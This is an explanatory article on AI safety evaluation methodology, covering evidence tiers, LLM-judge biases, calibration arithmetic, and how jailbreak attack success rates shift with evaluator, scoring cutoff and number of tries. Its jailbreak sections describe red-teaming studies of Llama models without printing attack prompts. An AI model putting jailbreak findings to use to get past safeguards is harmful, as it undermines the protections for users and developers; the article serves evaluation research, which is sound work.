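# Evidence tiers in AI safety reporting: why retrospective, LLM-judge and expert-annotated results are kept apart

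## The kinds of evidence behind a safety number

Developers, governments and outside researchers test large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents) for harmful behaviour. They send a model requests and judge whether each output is acceptable. Much of this work reaches the public as a single rate, such as the share of answers that were unsafe. Sorting results into evidence tiers separates rates that rest on different kinds of data or judgement. The practice has no agreed vocabulary, so its terms need defining.

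A report that 6% of a model's answers were unsafe is hard to interpret without knowing which queries it was answering. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 9,415 Chinese queries to four models. Of the queries, 538 were plainly worded and 8,877 disguised the same risky content, for instance in an acrostic. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 0.93% to 3.35% on the plain queries and from 11.68% to 30.05% on the disguised ones. A rate of 6% would therefore be worse than all four models' results on plain queries but better than all four on disguised ones. The overall rates, 11.06% to 28.43%, were high mostly because 94% of the queries were disguised.

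The date matters too, because the model behind a product can change while the product's name stays the same. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, require authors to declare the uncertainty that comes from these changes and from any differences between the test setting and real use.

Papers also differ in how they define "unsafe", and some don't define it at all. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into harmful output. Most of the papers reported an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that an evaluator counts as successful. Only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none and 18 relied on the scoring model to determine what was harmful.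 To score the attempts, 39 papers used classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe), 35 used LLMs instructed to judge, 14 used programs that search for refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, often in combination. The review covers academic venues and self-described red teaming, so industry practice may differ.

Even with all of this settled, the number is still not a direct measure of the danger. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many safety metrics are proxies. For example, an evaluator of biological risk can check a model's answers about virology, or time how long volunteers need to draw up a plan, but will not stage an attack to measure the risk directly. Statisticians call the quantity that a number is meant to estimate the *estimand*. The estimand of the 6% might be the harmful share of a test set or of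 ordinary use, and evidence that is good for one can be nearly worthless for the other.

### Data origin and label source

A *label* is the verdict on one model output or event, such as "harmful" or "not harmful". The *label source* is whoever or whatever gave that verdict. Authors often describe safety results as retrospective, LLM-judged or expert-annotated, and readers can easily mistake these terms for a ranking.

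*Retrospective evidence* comes from records that existed before anyone asked the question, such as logs, archived runs or incident reports. *Evaluating Agent Skills for Version-Specific Plugin Migration* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used an archive of 64 reports in which a coding agent had diagnosed what must change when a software plugin moves to a new version. The agent wrote half of them with a "skill", a package of instructions and reference material, and half without. The average score was 98.75 out of 100 with the skill and 93.83 without it. Investigators of safety incidents work with the same kind of material. Old records can capture failures that no test designer foresaw, and after an accident they may be the only evidence. Their weakness is that people kept them for other purposes. Liu and colleagues could not treat their tasks as fresh, because the skill's developers had already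 been exposed to the task pool, and a newer comparison survived only as scores, without the original answers. In a *prospective test*, the testers fix the cases, the conditions and the scoring before they collect any data.

An *LLM judge*, or autograder, is a language model that labels the outputs of another model. One such judge had scored the 64 archived reports criterion by criterion, making 328 decisions. A judge can apply the same written criteria to thousands of outputs and give a reason each time, so it is useful for tracking many versions of a model and finding answers that deserve a closer look. It can also be confidently wrong. One archived report proposed a check to keep file access inside a permitted folder. The check accepted "..", the path to the parent folder, but the judge gave the check full credit. Liu and colleagues caught the defect on review and confirmed it by running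 the code. They then had models from two other families rescore the whole archive. The new scores put the skill's benefit at 10.63 and 6.09 points, compared with 4.92 from the original judge.

*Expert annotation* means labels from people with relevant training who follow written criteria. Experts are the natural choice where a lay reader could not tell a sound answer from a dangerous one. For *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise how urgently a patient needs care, physicians gave five ratings to each case that had no usable label already. Experts do not always agree, and 217 of the 667 cases went into a separate "ambiguous" group because their ratings were too far apart. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.041 in that group and 0.863 in the other 450 cases. Sorting cases by agreement guarantees such a gap, so the size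 of the ambiguous group is more informative. About a third of the cases had no settled expert answer. Experts can also be unreliable outside their field. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who programs can tell whether code would work, yet may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

Ordinary programs also label outputs. A common script counts an attack as successful whenever the answer contains no refusal phrase. Other programs run code the model wrote and check the result. These programs give the same output the same label every time and cost almost nothing to run, but they test only the conditions written into them, which may be a poor measure of harm.

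"Retrospective" describes where the data came from, while "LLM-judge" and "expert-annotated" describe who or what labelled it. The three terms therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale. Expert-annotated evidence is not a stronger category than retrospective evidence, for example, because experts can label old logs, and the result is then both.

Studies can be placed in a grid by data origin and label source. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians grade one model's answers to 159 clinical items to check an automated grader. The items came from older, de-identified laboratory reports, but the labels apply to the model's new answers. *Adaptive Ecological Momentary Assessment with a Hybrid Language Model* (2026) retrospectively evaluates a system for the short questionnaires that people fill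 in during daily life. It combines expert review of 22 cases with LLM-judge comparisons on sets of 75.

| Data origin | Program | LLM judge | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospective test | Search for refusal phrases in 2,080 answers generated for the study (Wan and colleagues) | Instructed judges on the same 2,080 answers (Wan and colleagues) | Three physicians on new answers to 159 clinical items (Zhao and colleagues) |
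| Retrospective records | Running the archived folder check on seven test paths (Liu and colleagues) | Scores for 64 archived reports (Liu and colleagues) | Plugin authors' review of ten archived reports (Liu and colleagues) |

Placing a study in the upper row takes some trust, since outsiders can seldom check when its authors fixed the scoring. A study's cell also doesn't guarantee its quality. The plugin authors in the lower right knew their subject, but they did not work blind, and they followed an earlier AI-assisted review whose author had seen the original verdicts. The re-scoring by two other model families was more disciplined in this respect, because Liu and colleagues wrote the plan before either model had produced a verdict. That evidence is still retrospective because the re-scoring used old reports. Grading quality within a cell is a separate task, and medicine has formal systems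 for it.

Some label sets belong in more than one column. Yang and colleagues took their labels from several models under an agreement rule, and three safety experts then audited subsets without seeing those labels. In one of the label sets behind *Before You Continue* (2026), a study of whether chat assistants notice time-sensitive dangers, a fixed rule assigned 13,223 of 41,367 labels, LLM judges supplied most of the rest, and 233 were later corrections. It would be imprecise to call such a set "judge-labelled", and "human-checked" would overstate how much of it people reviewed.

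### The meanings of "tier"

Papers that sort evidence into tiers use quite different criteria. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), on AI in software development, ranks documents by type, from peer-reviewed papers at the top to blog posts and vendor material at the bottom. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) sorts prompts by how many of five automated judges gave them the same label; all five agreed on 2,170 of 3,133 prompts. Liu and colleagues rank comparisons by how complete their archived runs are, placing the one with surviving answers, verdicts and execution records above those with only summaries or scores. The NeurIPS proposal has tiers of disclosure, which limit how strong a claim authors may make when they cannot release the material behind it.

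Here, an *evidence tier* is a group of results that share a data origin and a label source and that authors report together. Each tier corresponds to one cell of the grid, and the tiers are not ranked. *Pooling* means merging results from different tiers into one rate, average or score. Liu and colleagues kept their less complete records out of the main estimate. The questionnaire study analysed its expert and judge results separately. Pooling them would have been hard to justify, because in at least one of the judge analyses the models compared a different pair of systems from the one the experts had seen, and it is unclear what an average of those verdicts would have estimated.

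### One hundred outputs, labelled twice

To learn how well a judge can stand in for experts, researchers collect a *calibration sample*, a set of outputs with both a judge label and a reference label. The *reference standard* is the set of labels they treat as correct for this comparison. In the invented example below, the experts' labels are the reference standard, and the judge's figure is the 6% from above.

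| | Experts: harmful | Experts: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Judge passes | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The *base rate*, the share of outputs that are actually harmful, is 8%. *Sensitivity*, the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, is 4 of 8, or 50%. *Specificity*, the share of harmless outputs that it passes, is 90 of 92, or 97.8%. The judge misses half of the harmful outputs, but the share it flags, 6%, is only two points below the base rate because its two false alarms partly offset its four misses.

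*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general relation. The paper writes it for correct answers, but it holds equally for harmful ones:

judged rate = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)

With the numbers in the table, 0.08 × 0.50 + 0.92 × 0.022 comes to 0.06. The raw judged rate estimates how often the judge labels an output harmful. It equals the true rate only if the judge is perfect or its two kinds of error happen to cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that these errors bias the score in opposite directions, and that the base rate determines which has the larger effect. If only 1% of outputs were harmful, the judge in the table would flag about 2.7%, making a very safe model look worse than it is. If 40% were harmful, it would flag about 21%, making a dangerous model look far safer than it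 is. Formulas for correcting this bias use a calibration sample.

Plain agreement hides most of this. The judge and experts agree on 94 of the 100 outputs, but a judge that passed everything would agree with the experts on 92. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would give, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. From the totals in the table, both would label an output "harmful" by chance with probability 0.06 × 0.08 and "harmless" with probability 0.94 × 0.92, which add up to 0.87. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance. For this judge it is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, and for a judge that passes everything it is 0.

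What a high kappa shows depends on who the raters are. *Before You Continue* reports that two LLM judges agreed on 952 of 986 responses, for a kappa of 0.93. When a human annotator audited a related set of labels, kappa was 0.53. The sets differ, so the two values are not strictly comparable, but agreement between LLM judges cannot serve as evidence that they agree with people. Human experts can also disagree with each other, so the reference standard is not always reliable. The automated grader in Zhao and colleagues' study reached a kappa of 0.86 against the majority of the three physicians. On criteria about applying medical evidence to a patient, the grader's kappa fell to 0.70, and individual physicians reached only 0.48 to 0.69 against a reference drawn from their colleagues. Wan and colleagues took their human labels from one person and call those labels an explicit reference rather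 than ground truth.

A judge's error rates also depend on the material used to measure them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that some common reliability statistics partly reflect the sample of answers, so assessing the judge itself requires trusted labels or reworded instructions. The judge in that paper accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a different mix of lines would have produced a different error rate. For agents, which are models that act over many steps, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge's errors can depend on the record of steps it reads, so its error rates on one agent can't be assumed to hold for another. This result has not yet been tested on real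 agent evaluations with live judges.

### Why judges spread, and how they lean

The case for LLM judges is mostly that they save money and time. *LLM judges on trial*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes human grading as expensive and slow, and attributes the turn to autograders to the growing volume of evaluations. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared pairs of answers on five criteria and gave written reasons, at 12 minutes per pair and an average of $25 an hour, or about $5 a pair. At that pace, one person would need about 7,500 hours to read the 37,660 records in Yang and colleagues' Chinese test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that judges also allow continuous monitoring, but that most existing pipelines either treat the judge's output as truth or adjust it with rules of thumb.

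Random mistakes by an LLM judge would matter less than systematic biases, since they add noise to a comparison between models without favouring either one. UK AISI lists biases that appear systematic, including favouring models from the judge's own family, longer answers and certain styles. Its accompanying paper, *Skewed Score* (2025), presents a statistical model that estimates such biases together with the scores, though so far only on simulated data.

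A judge's favour for its own model family is hard to measure because a strong family deserves to win more often. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open-weight models judge pairs of answers from all four. They measured whether a family's answers drew more support from their own family's judge than from the other three judges. All four families showed a lift, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. The simpler method, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, made the Qwen judge look heavily biased (16 points) and the Yi judge not biased at all. Mikhailov and colleagues, using twelve judges and human preferences in seven languages, found favour of 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model. The average was 5.7 points for overall quality and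 1.7 for safety. The lower safety figure is only mildly reassuring, because their annotators saw no safety difference in 94.6% of the pairs and the guidelines excluded refusals.

For safety work, style may be the more serious problem. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology to the start of a copy of an answer and asked eleven LLM judges which version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, since both had the same harmful content. Most judges preferred the apologetic copy, in the worst case by a net 98%, probably because refusals tend to open with an apology, so apologies correlate with safety without causing it. The effect shrank when the answers came from two different models, but with five of the judges it still shifted a model's win rate by 10 points or more. The judges were models from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones may do better. Surface features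 can affect people's judgments too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges.

The evidence that LLM judges favor longer answers is mixed. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and humans in 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap widened to 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other, although longer answers may also contain more of value. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports a strong preference for longer answers in Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and a slight preference for shorter ones in Claude Sonnet 4. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened answers without changing their meaning and asked judges about safety, no model's win rate changed by more than 2.5 points under any judge. Length bias seems to be a bigger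 concern for rankings of general quality than for judgments of harm.

Head-to-head comparisons can also depend on the order in which the answers appear. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, the winner changed in 55.4% of verdicts when the two answers were swapped. This bias does not affect a figure like the 6%, which comes from a judge that labels one answer at a time.

Adding more judges has limited benefit. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a panel of models was more robust and closer to human labels than single judges, though apologies and other surface cues still had an effect. In Mikhailov and colleagues' newer test, a majority vote did not beat the best single judge. The five strongest judges agreed with each other (kappa 0.46) more than with the human annotators (0.28), and on 8.9% of comparisons all five agreed on a verdict that contradicted the human annotator's. Each comparison had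 only one annotator, though with a later review, so some of these disagreements may be due to human error. Where all five judges are wrong, only labels from outside the panel can reveal the error.

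## Jailbreak test answers scored by eight evaluators

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers use attack success rates to compare jailbreak methods and models' resistance to them. To see how much these rates depend on the evaluator, Wan and colleagues had eight evaluators score the same 2,080 answers. They generated the answers by running two jailbreak methods on two open-weight models from Meta, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The 520 harmful requests came from AdvBench, the dataset that the papers in their review reused most often.

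One evaluator was a program that searched for 37 refusal phrases. Three were classifiers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the classifier from the HarmBench test suite, and OpenAI's Moderation service. The other four were prompts that Wan and colleagues took from papers in their review and used with a single LLM judge, GPT-4o. Two asked for a score and two for a plain verdict, and one of each type spelled out what counts as harm.

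To provide a human reference, the first author labelled the 1,040 answers from one of the jailbreak methods without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. The criterion came from a pilot on 520 other answers and stayed fixed during the labelling. For requests about weapons, hacking or serious violence, an answer counted as a success if it went along with the request and offered steps, even steps that would not work. An answer that agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce did not count. For milder requests, such as fake news, the content had to be capable of causing harm, so an obvious joke did not count.

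| Evaluator | Llama-2 success rate | Llama-3 success rate | Kappa with human labels | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Refusal-phrase search | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
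| GPT-4o, score of 1–5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, verdict, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, score of 0–10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, verdict, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

The jailbreak success rate ranges from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator, and the evaluators' kappas range from 0.21 to 0.81. All eight agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, rejecting 918 and accepting 10. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers the annotator had labelled as successes.

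With so few successes, the results depend heavily on one person's labels. If a second annotator had labeled ten of the disputed answers differently, the human rate could have moved by about a point, and the order of the evaluators might have changed. Wan and colleagues had no second annotator, so it is unclear how likely this is.

An evaluator can also match the annotator's total while misjudging individual answers. The GPT-4o prompt that asks for a score from 1 to 5 produced 48 successes, as many as the annotator found, but 16 of these were false positives, offset by 16 successes that it missed. For this reason, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that matching success rates do not validate an evaluator. Validation requires comparing the evaluator's verdicts with the annotator's on each answer.

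False alarms matter more when successes are rare. The refusal-phrase search counted 27 of the 992 answers that the annotator considered failures as successes. That is only 2.7% of the failures, but it made up 40% of the 68 successes that the search counted. The effect also applies to LLM judges. For the strongest judge in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), only 25% of warnings would point to a real fault if 1% of cases contained one, and 63% would if 5% of cases did.

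When an evaluator gives a score, researchers have to choose a cutoff for success. Wan and colleagues counted a score of 3 or more on the 1-to-5 scale, which gave a success rate of 4.6%. Counting only the maximum score, as some of the papers they reviewed do, lowers the rate to 1.3% and kappa from 0.65 to 0.31 on the same judgments. The rate from the 0-to-10 judge stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% at every cutoff they tried, because its scores cluster at the two ends of the scale. Readers cannot tell from the final rate alone whether the cutoff mattered.

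*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled answers, one of which has three annotators per answer. The most accurate on both was JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of answers in the first set and 95.2% in the second. JADES's creators assembled the first set, which could have favoured it, but a rival evaluator's creators assembled the second. An evaluator can be fairly accurate and still misstate the jailbreak success rate. On the second set, the JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the successes it reported were successes according to the human labels. Mu's figures imply that it counted about 85 successes among 330 answers, compared with 73 in the human labels.

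### Opposite rankings of the same two models

By the human labels, the two Llama models were about equally vulnerable, and six of the eight evaluators also put them within a percentage point of each other. The other two disagreed about which was worse, with the HarmBench classifier giving 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, and OpenAI Moderation giving 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the OpenAI difference remained statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Still, a researcher who used only one of these two evaluators could have reported either model as more vulnerable, depending on which evaluator they chose.

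The two rankings reflect different kinds of errors. The HarmBench classifier found 17 of the 22 labelled successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama-3. Most of the successes it missed on Llama-3 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation raised 11 false alarms on Llama-2 and 34 on Llama-3. The refusal-phrase search classified 32 of those 34 answers as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation checks the answer without the request and can flag a refusal that mentions bombs.

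Larger differences were much more reliable. All eight evaluators scored the second jailbreak method above the first, by between 58.1 and 91.0 points. Nobody labelled the second method's answers by hand, so the exact gap is uncertain, but only an enormous error would reverse the ranking.

Other studies mostly support this distinction between wide gaps and near-ties. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried twelve wordings of a judge's prompt on fixed answers from six models. The rankings were similar, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. The safest and least safe models kept their places, while those in the middle sometimes swapped. In *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety benchmark, the average attack success rate on a group of tests was 33.1% with one judge and 24.0% with another, but the most and least vulnerable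 of the twelve models stayed the same. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI that acts in physical settings, reports that two replacement judges changed the scores of five models by about one point on average, and only models within 1.9 points of each other changed order.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports the closest agreement, in cybersecurity, where two LLM judges gave the same verdict on 99.6% of answers across 22 tasks, with a kappa of 0.99. At least some of those tasks call for a letter or a true-or-false answer, which leaves little to interpret. Judges have far more room to disagree about whether a fake news story could do harm.

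These four results are good evidence that swapping one capable LLM judge for another often has little effect on rankings. They are weaker evidence that the rankings are right, because they compare judges with other judges, not with people. They also don't cover the very different types of evaluator used in the jailbreak literature.

### When two success rates can be compared

In the NeurIPS position paper *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They say two rates can be compared only if their estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid measurement of its own estimand. They draw an analogy with clinical trials. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three, those figures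 do not show that the new drug is better. A larger sample would not help, because the two figures measure different things.

Their main example of this mistake is an earlier study that compared two jailbreak methods on one model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers generated eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. For the second, they generated only one answer per request. The 89% therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single answer does.

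The gap between those two quantities can be huge. Suppose that each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *K* tries then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If a method works on 1% of independent tries (*p* = 0.01), the chance of at least one success in *K* = 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The same method, model and judge would therefore give a success rate of 1% when each try is counted separately and about 98% when one success in 392 tries is enough.

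There is also no general way to convert one rate into the other. Suppose a model always answers 20% of harmful requests and never answers the rest. Its success rate is 20% whether the tester tries each request once or 49 times. If another model has a 20% chance of answering any request on each try, its single-try rate is also 20%, but its rate over 49 tries is almost 100%. The single-try rate is an average, so it doesn't show how the chance of success varies between requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this on one Llama 2 model, where the single-try rate stayed at around 20% under most generation settings, while the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose considerably under some of them.

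Repeated tries make it hard to tell how much a jailbreak method contributes. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from another study to a smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak and generated 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The other study had reported 31% for the same requests with no jailbreak and one answer each, and 88% for its best jailbreak with about 50 tries. The judges were not identical, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over 31% may come from the extra tries.

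Either way of counting can be valid. The rate over many tries is relevant to a persistent attacker who can easily repeat a request and recognise a useful answer. The single-try rate is closer to what happens when someone asks once. Researchers have to state which rate they are reporting and use the same one on both sides of a comparison.

Repeated tries also give the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues consider a hypothetical judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes. If it scores 50 answers per request and one success is enough, it will report success on about 39.5% of requests even when every answer is harmless. A judge that looks reliable on single answers can therefore be unusable for measuring the success rate over many tries, so researchers need to check it under the counting rule they use.

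Validity, the other condition, can fail before anyone scores an answer. The study with the 160 requests had reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for political activities, a category OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy. They concluded that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, be borderline for seven and not break it for two. Several of the requests only asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign emails. Even if the judge detects compliance accurately, a high rate of compliance with such requests is weak evidence about safety.

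### Judge errors and the observed rate

A judge's reported successes are the real ones that it catches plus the failures that it mistakes for successes. The share of failures that it mistakes in this way, 1 − specificity, is its false positive rate. The earlier formula for a judged rate therefore applies to attack success rates too:

expected observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

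The rate is "expected" because any particular sample of answers will vary around it.

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two systems, subtracting one system's equation from the other's gives

expected observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier is positive for any judge that does better than chance, so the more vulnerable system still scores as more vulnerable on average. With a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84, for example, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6 points.

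This reassurance does not hold if the judge's errors differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but the attack success rates expected from its scores are 46% for system A and 60% for system B.

The error rates follow from those figures. At a true rate of 50%, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so an accuracy of 80% means that sensitivity exceeds the false positive rate by 0.60. The observed rate is the average of sensitivity and the false positive rate, so these two add up to 0.92 for system A and 1.20 for system B. Solving each pair of equations gives a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 for A, and 0.90 and 0.30 for B. Out of 100 answers from each system, the judge would do the following:

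| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Successes caught | 38 | 45 |
| False alarms | 8 | 15 |
| Observed successes | 46 | 60 |
| Total errors | 20 | 20 |

The judge makes 20 errors on each system, mostly misses on A and mostly false alarms on B. Its accuracy is 80% on both, so even separate accuracy figures for each system would not show this difference.

The HarmBench classifier's results on the Llama models are a real case of the same problem. On Llama-2, it flagged 23 of 520 answers (4.4%), of which 17 were real successes and 6 were false alarms. On Llama-3, it flagged 10 (1.9%), all of them real successes. Chouldechova and colleagues point to another case in earlier work, where both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often counted a harmless style of response from Claude 2.1 as harmful. Such false alarms were rare on other models.

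A judge's errors can also differ between systems because it favours models from its own family. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, favoured the model from its own provider by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Excluding judges from a model's own provider changed the ranking of the models. This evidence is weaker because the test had only 50 prompts and the confidence interval for a second estimate of the effect included zero.

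Suites such as HarmBench prescribe a single evaluator, which removes an important source of difference between papers. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because the problem remains in their example even though the same judge scores both systems. They recommend that researchers report the judge's performance separately for each target model and jailbreak method.

That advice is sound, but following it takes a lot of labelling. Wan and colleagues labelled 1,040 answers and still had only 26 successful attacks on Llama-3 for measuring sensitivity. The HarmBench classifier identified 10 of the 26, a sensitivity of 38%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22% to 57%. When successful attacks are rare, measuring how a judge performs on each model requires either a very large number of labels or a way of choosing which answers to label.

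### Three causes of disagreement

Wan and colleagues trace the disagreements in their data to different criteria, mistakes by evaluators, and scoring choices made after the judgment.

Disagreements caused by different criteria are probably the hardest to resolve. In one case, Llama-3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o, using the verdict prompt with criteria, treated it as parody. Whether the attack succeeded depends on whether "success" means doing what the request asked or producing something that could cause harm. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 successes it missed were answers to misinformation requests.

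Nguyen and colleagues report a far larger gap. For one jailbreak method, a refusal-phrase search gave a success rate of 96.0%, while an LLM judge that looked for specific and convincing answers gave 2.7%. When they read 50 of the answers, they found that 31 merely restated the request in English. These answers contained no refusal, as the search indicated, but the absence of a refusal is a poor measure of harmful help. The 2.7% may not be accurate either, because nobody had checked that judge against independent human labels. Strictness alone can't explain the differences between evaluators, because a trained classifier gave a much higher success rate than the LLM judge for this method (62.7%) but a lower one for another method (0%, compared with the judge's 37.3%).

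Mistakes are cases where an evaluator is wrong by any reasonable criterion. OpenAI Moderation's false alarms on refusals are a clear example, since a refusal to explain how to build a bomb is not a successful attack under any of the definitions above. Researchers can use a calibration sample to correct for such mistakes statistically.

Scoring choices, such as the cutoff on a scale or the number of tries allowed per request, also affect results based on human labels. In one of Mu's datasets, annotators could call an attack failed, partly successful or successful, and Mu counted "partly successful" as a success. This is a choice of scoring rule, not an error in judging the answers, so the best an author can do is state the rule and, where the data allow it, show the result under other rules too.

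To find out why two evaluators disagree, someone has to read the disputed answers, and some will remain hard to classify. The cause still determines what a correction can achieve. If a researcher adjusts the HarmBench classifier's rate using Wan and colleagues' labels, the result estimates the success rate under their criterion. This is useful to someone who shares that criterion, but someone who prefers HarmBench's definition needs a different estimate. Averaging the eight evaluators' rates would be worse, since the average would not match any definition of success.

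The two misleading rankings need different responses. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look more vulnerable largely because it flagged refusals, and correcting for this should remove most of the gap. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer mainly because it rejected answers to misinformation requests that the annotator had accepted. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, and others may reflect HarmBench's stricter requirement that an answer be an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour. Anyone relying on the HarmBench ranking would have to justify that requirement and show that the gap persists in a larger sample.

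## Clinical answers scored by two LLM judges and by physicians

The choice of evaluator also affects how well a safety measure appears to work. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) tested a prompt meant to stop models from giving confident medical answers on too little evidence. Two LLM judges labelled the answers, and three physicians reviewed samples of them. Afrasyab, a physician, is the sole author of the July 2026 preprint, and his or her own company, Kinvectum AB, funded the work. The declaration that the funder had no role in the study's design is hard to accept, because the company's founder designed it. The company has no ties to the developers of the tested models.

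GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 each answered 300 cases twice, once with a standard prompt and once with an evidence prompt, which gave 1,200 pairs of answers. The standard prompt asked for an accurate and safe answer. The evidence prompt told the model to list the evidence it had and the evidence it lacked, judge whether the evidence was sufficient, and avoid a definitive diagnosis or treatment if it was not. The cases came from three public datasets of physicians' questions, health conversations and diagnostic cases. Most cases lacked relevant details, often because Afrasyab had removed them.

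Afrasyab calls the study retrospective because the cases already existed. But the answers were new, and Afrasyab fixed the main comparison and its judge in advance, so the study is closer to the prospective tests in the grid above. This placement is somewhat uncertain because Afrasyab had already run an interim analysis on earlier answers.

The main outcome was "unsafe overconfidence", meaning a definitive diagnosis, treatment or plan despite insufficient or contradictory evidence. The paper gives two definitions of an unsafe answer, one requiring that it neither states its uncertainty nor asks for the missing information, and the other requiring only one of these omissions. The two could produce very different rates of unsafe answers, because only 10.6% of answers to the standard prompt asked for missing information. Both judges used the same definition, but it is unclear which.

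GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model chosen in advance as the judge, flagged 592 of the 1,200 standard answers (49.3%) and 296 of the answers to the evidence prompt (24.7%). The reduction was 24.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.8 to 27.7). When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored the same pairs, the reduction was 13.1 points.

The two judges scored 3,534 answers in common, including some from an additional test with contradictory evidence. They agreed on 67%, for a kappa of only 0.19. GPT-5.4-nano flagged 1,147 answers that Sonnet passed, while Sonnet flagged 15 that GPT-5.4-nano passed. These figures imply that GPT-5.4-nano flagged about 39% of the answers and Sonnet about 7%.

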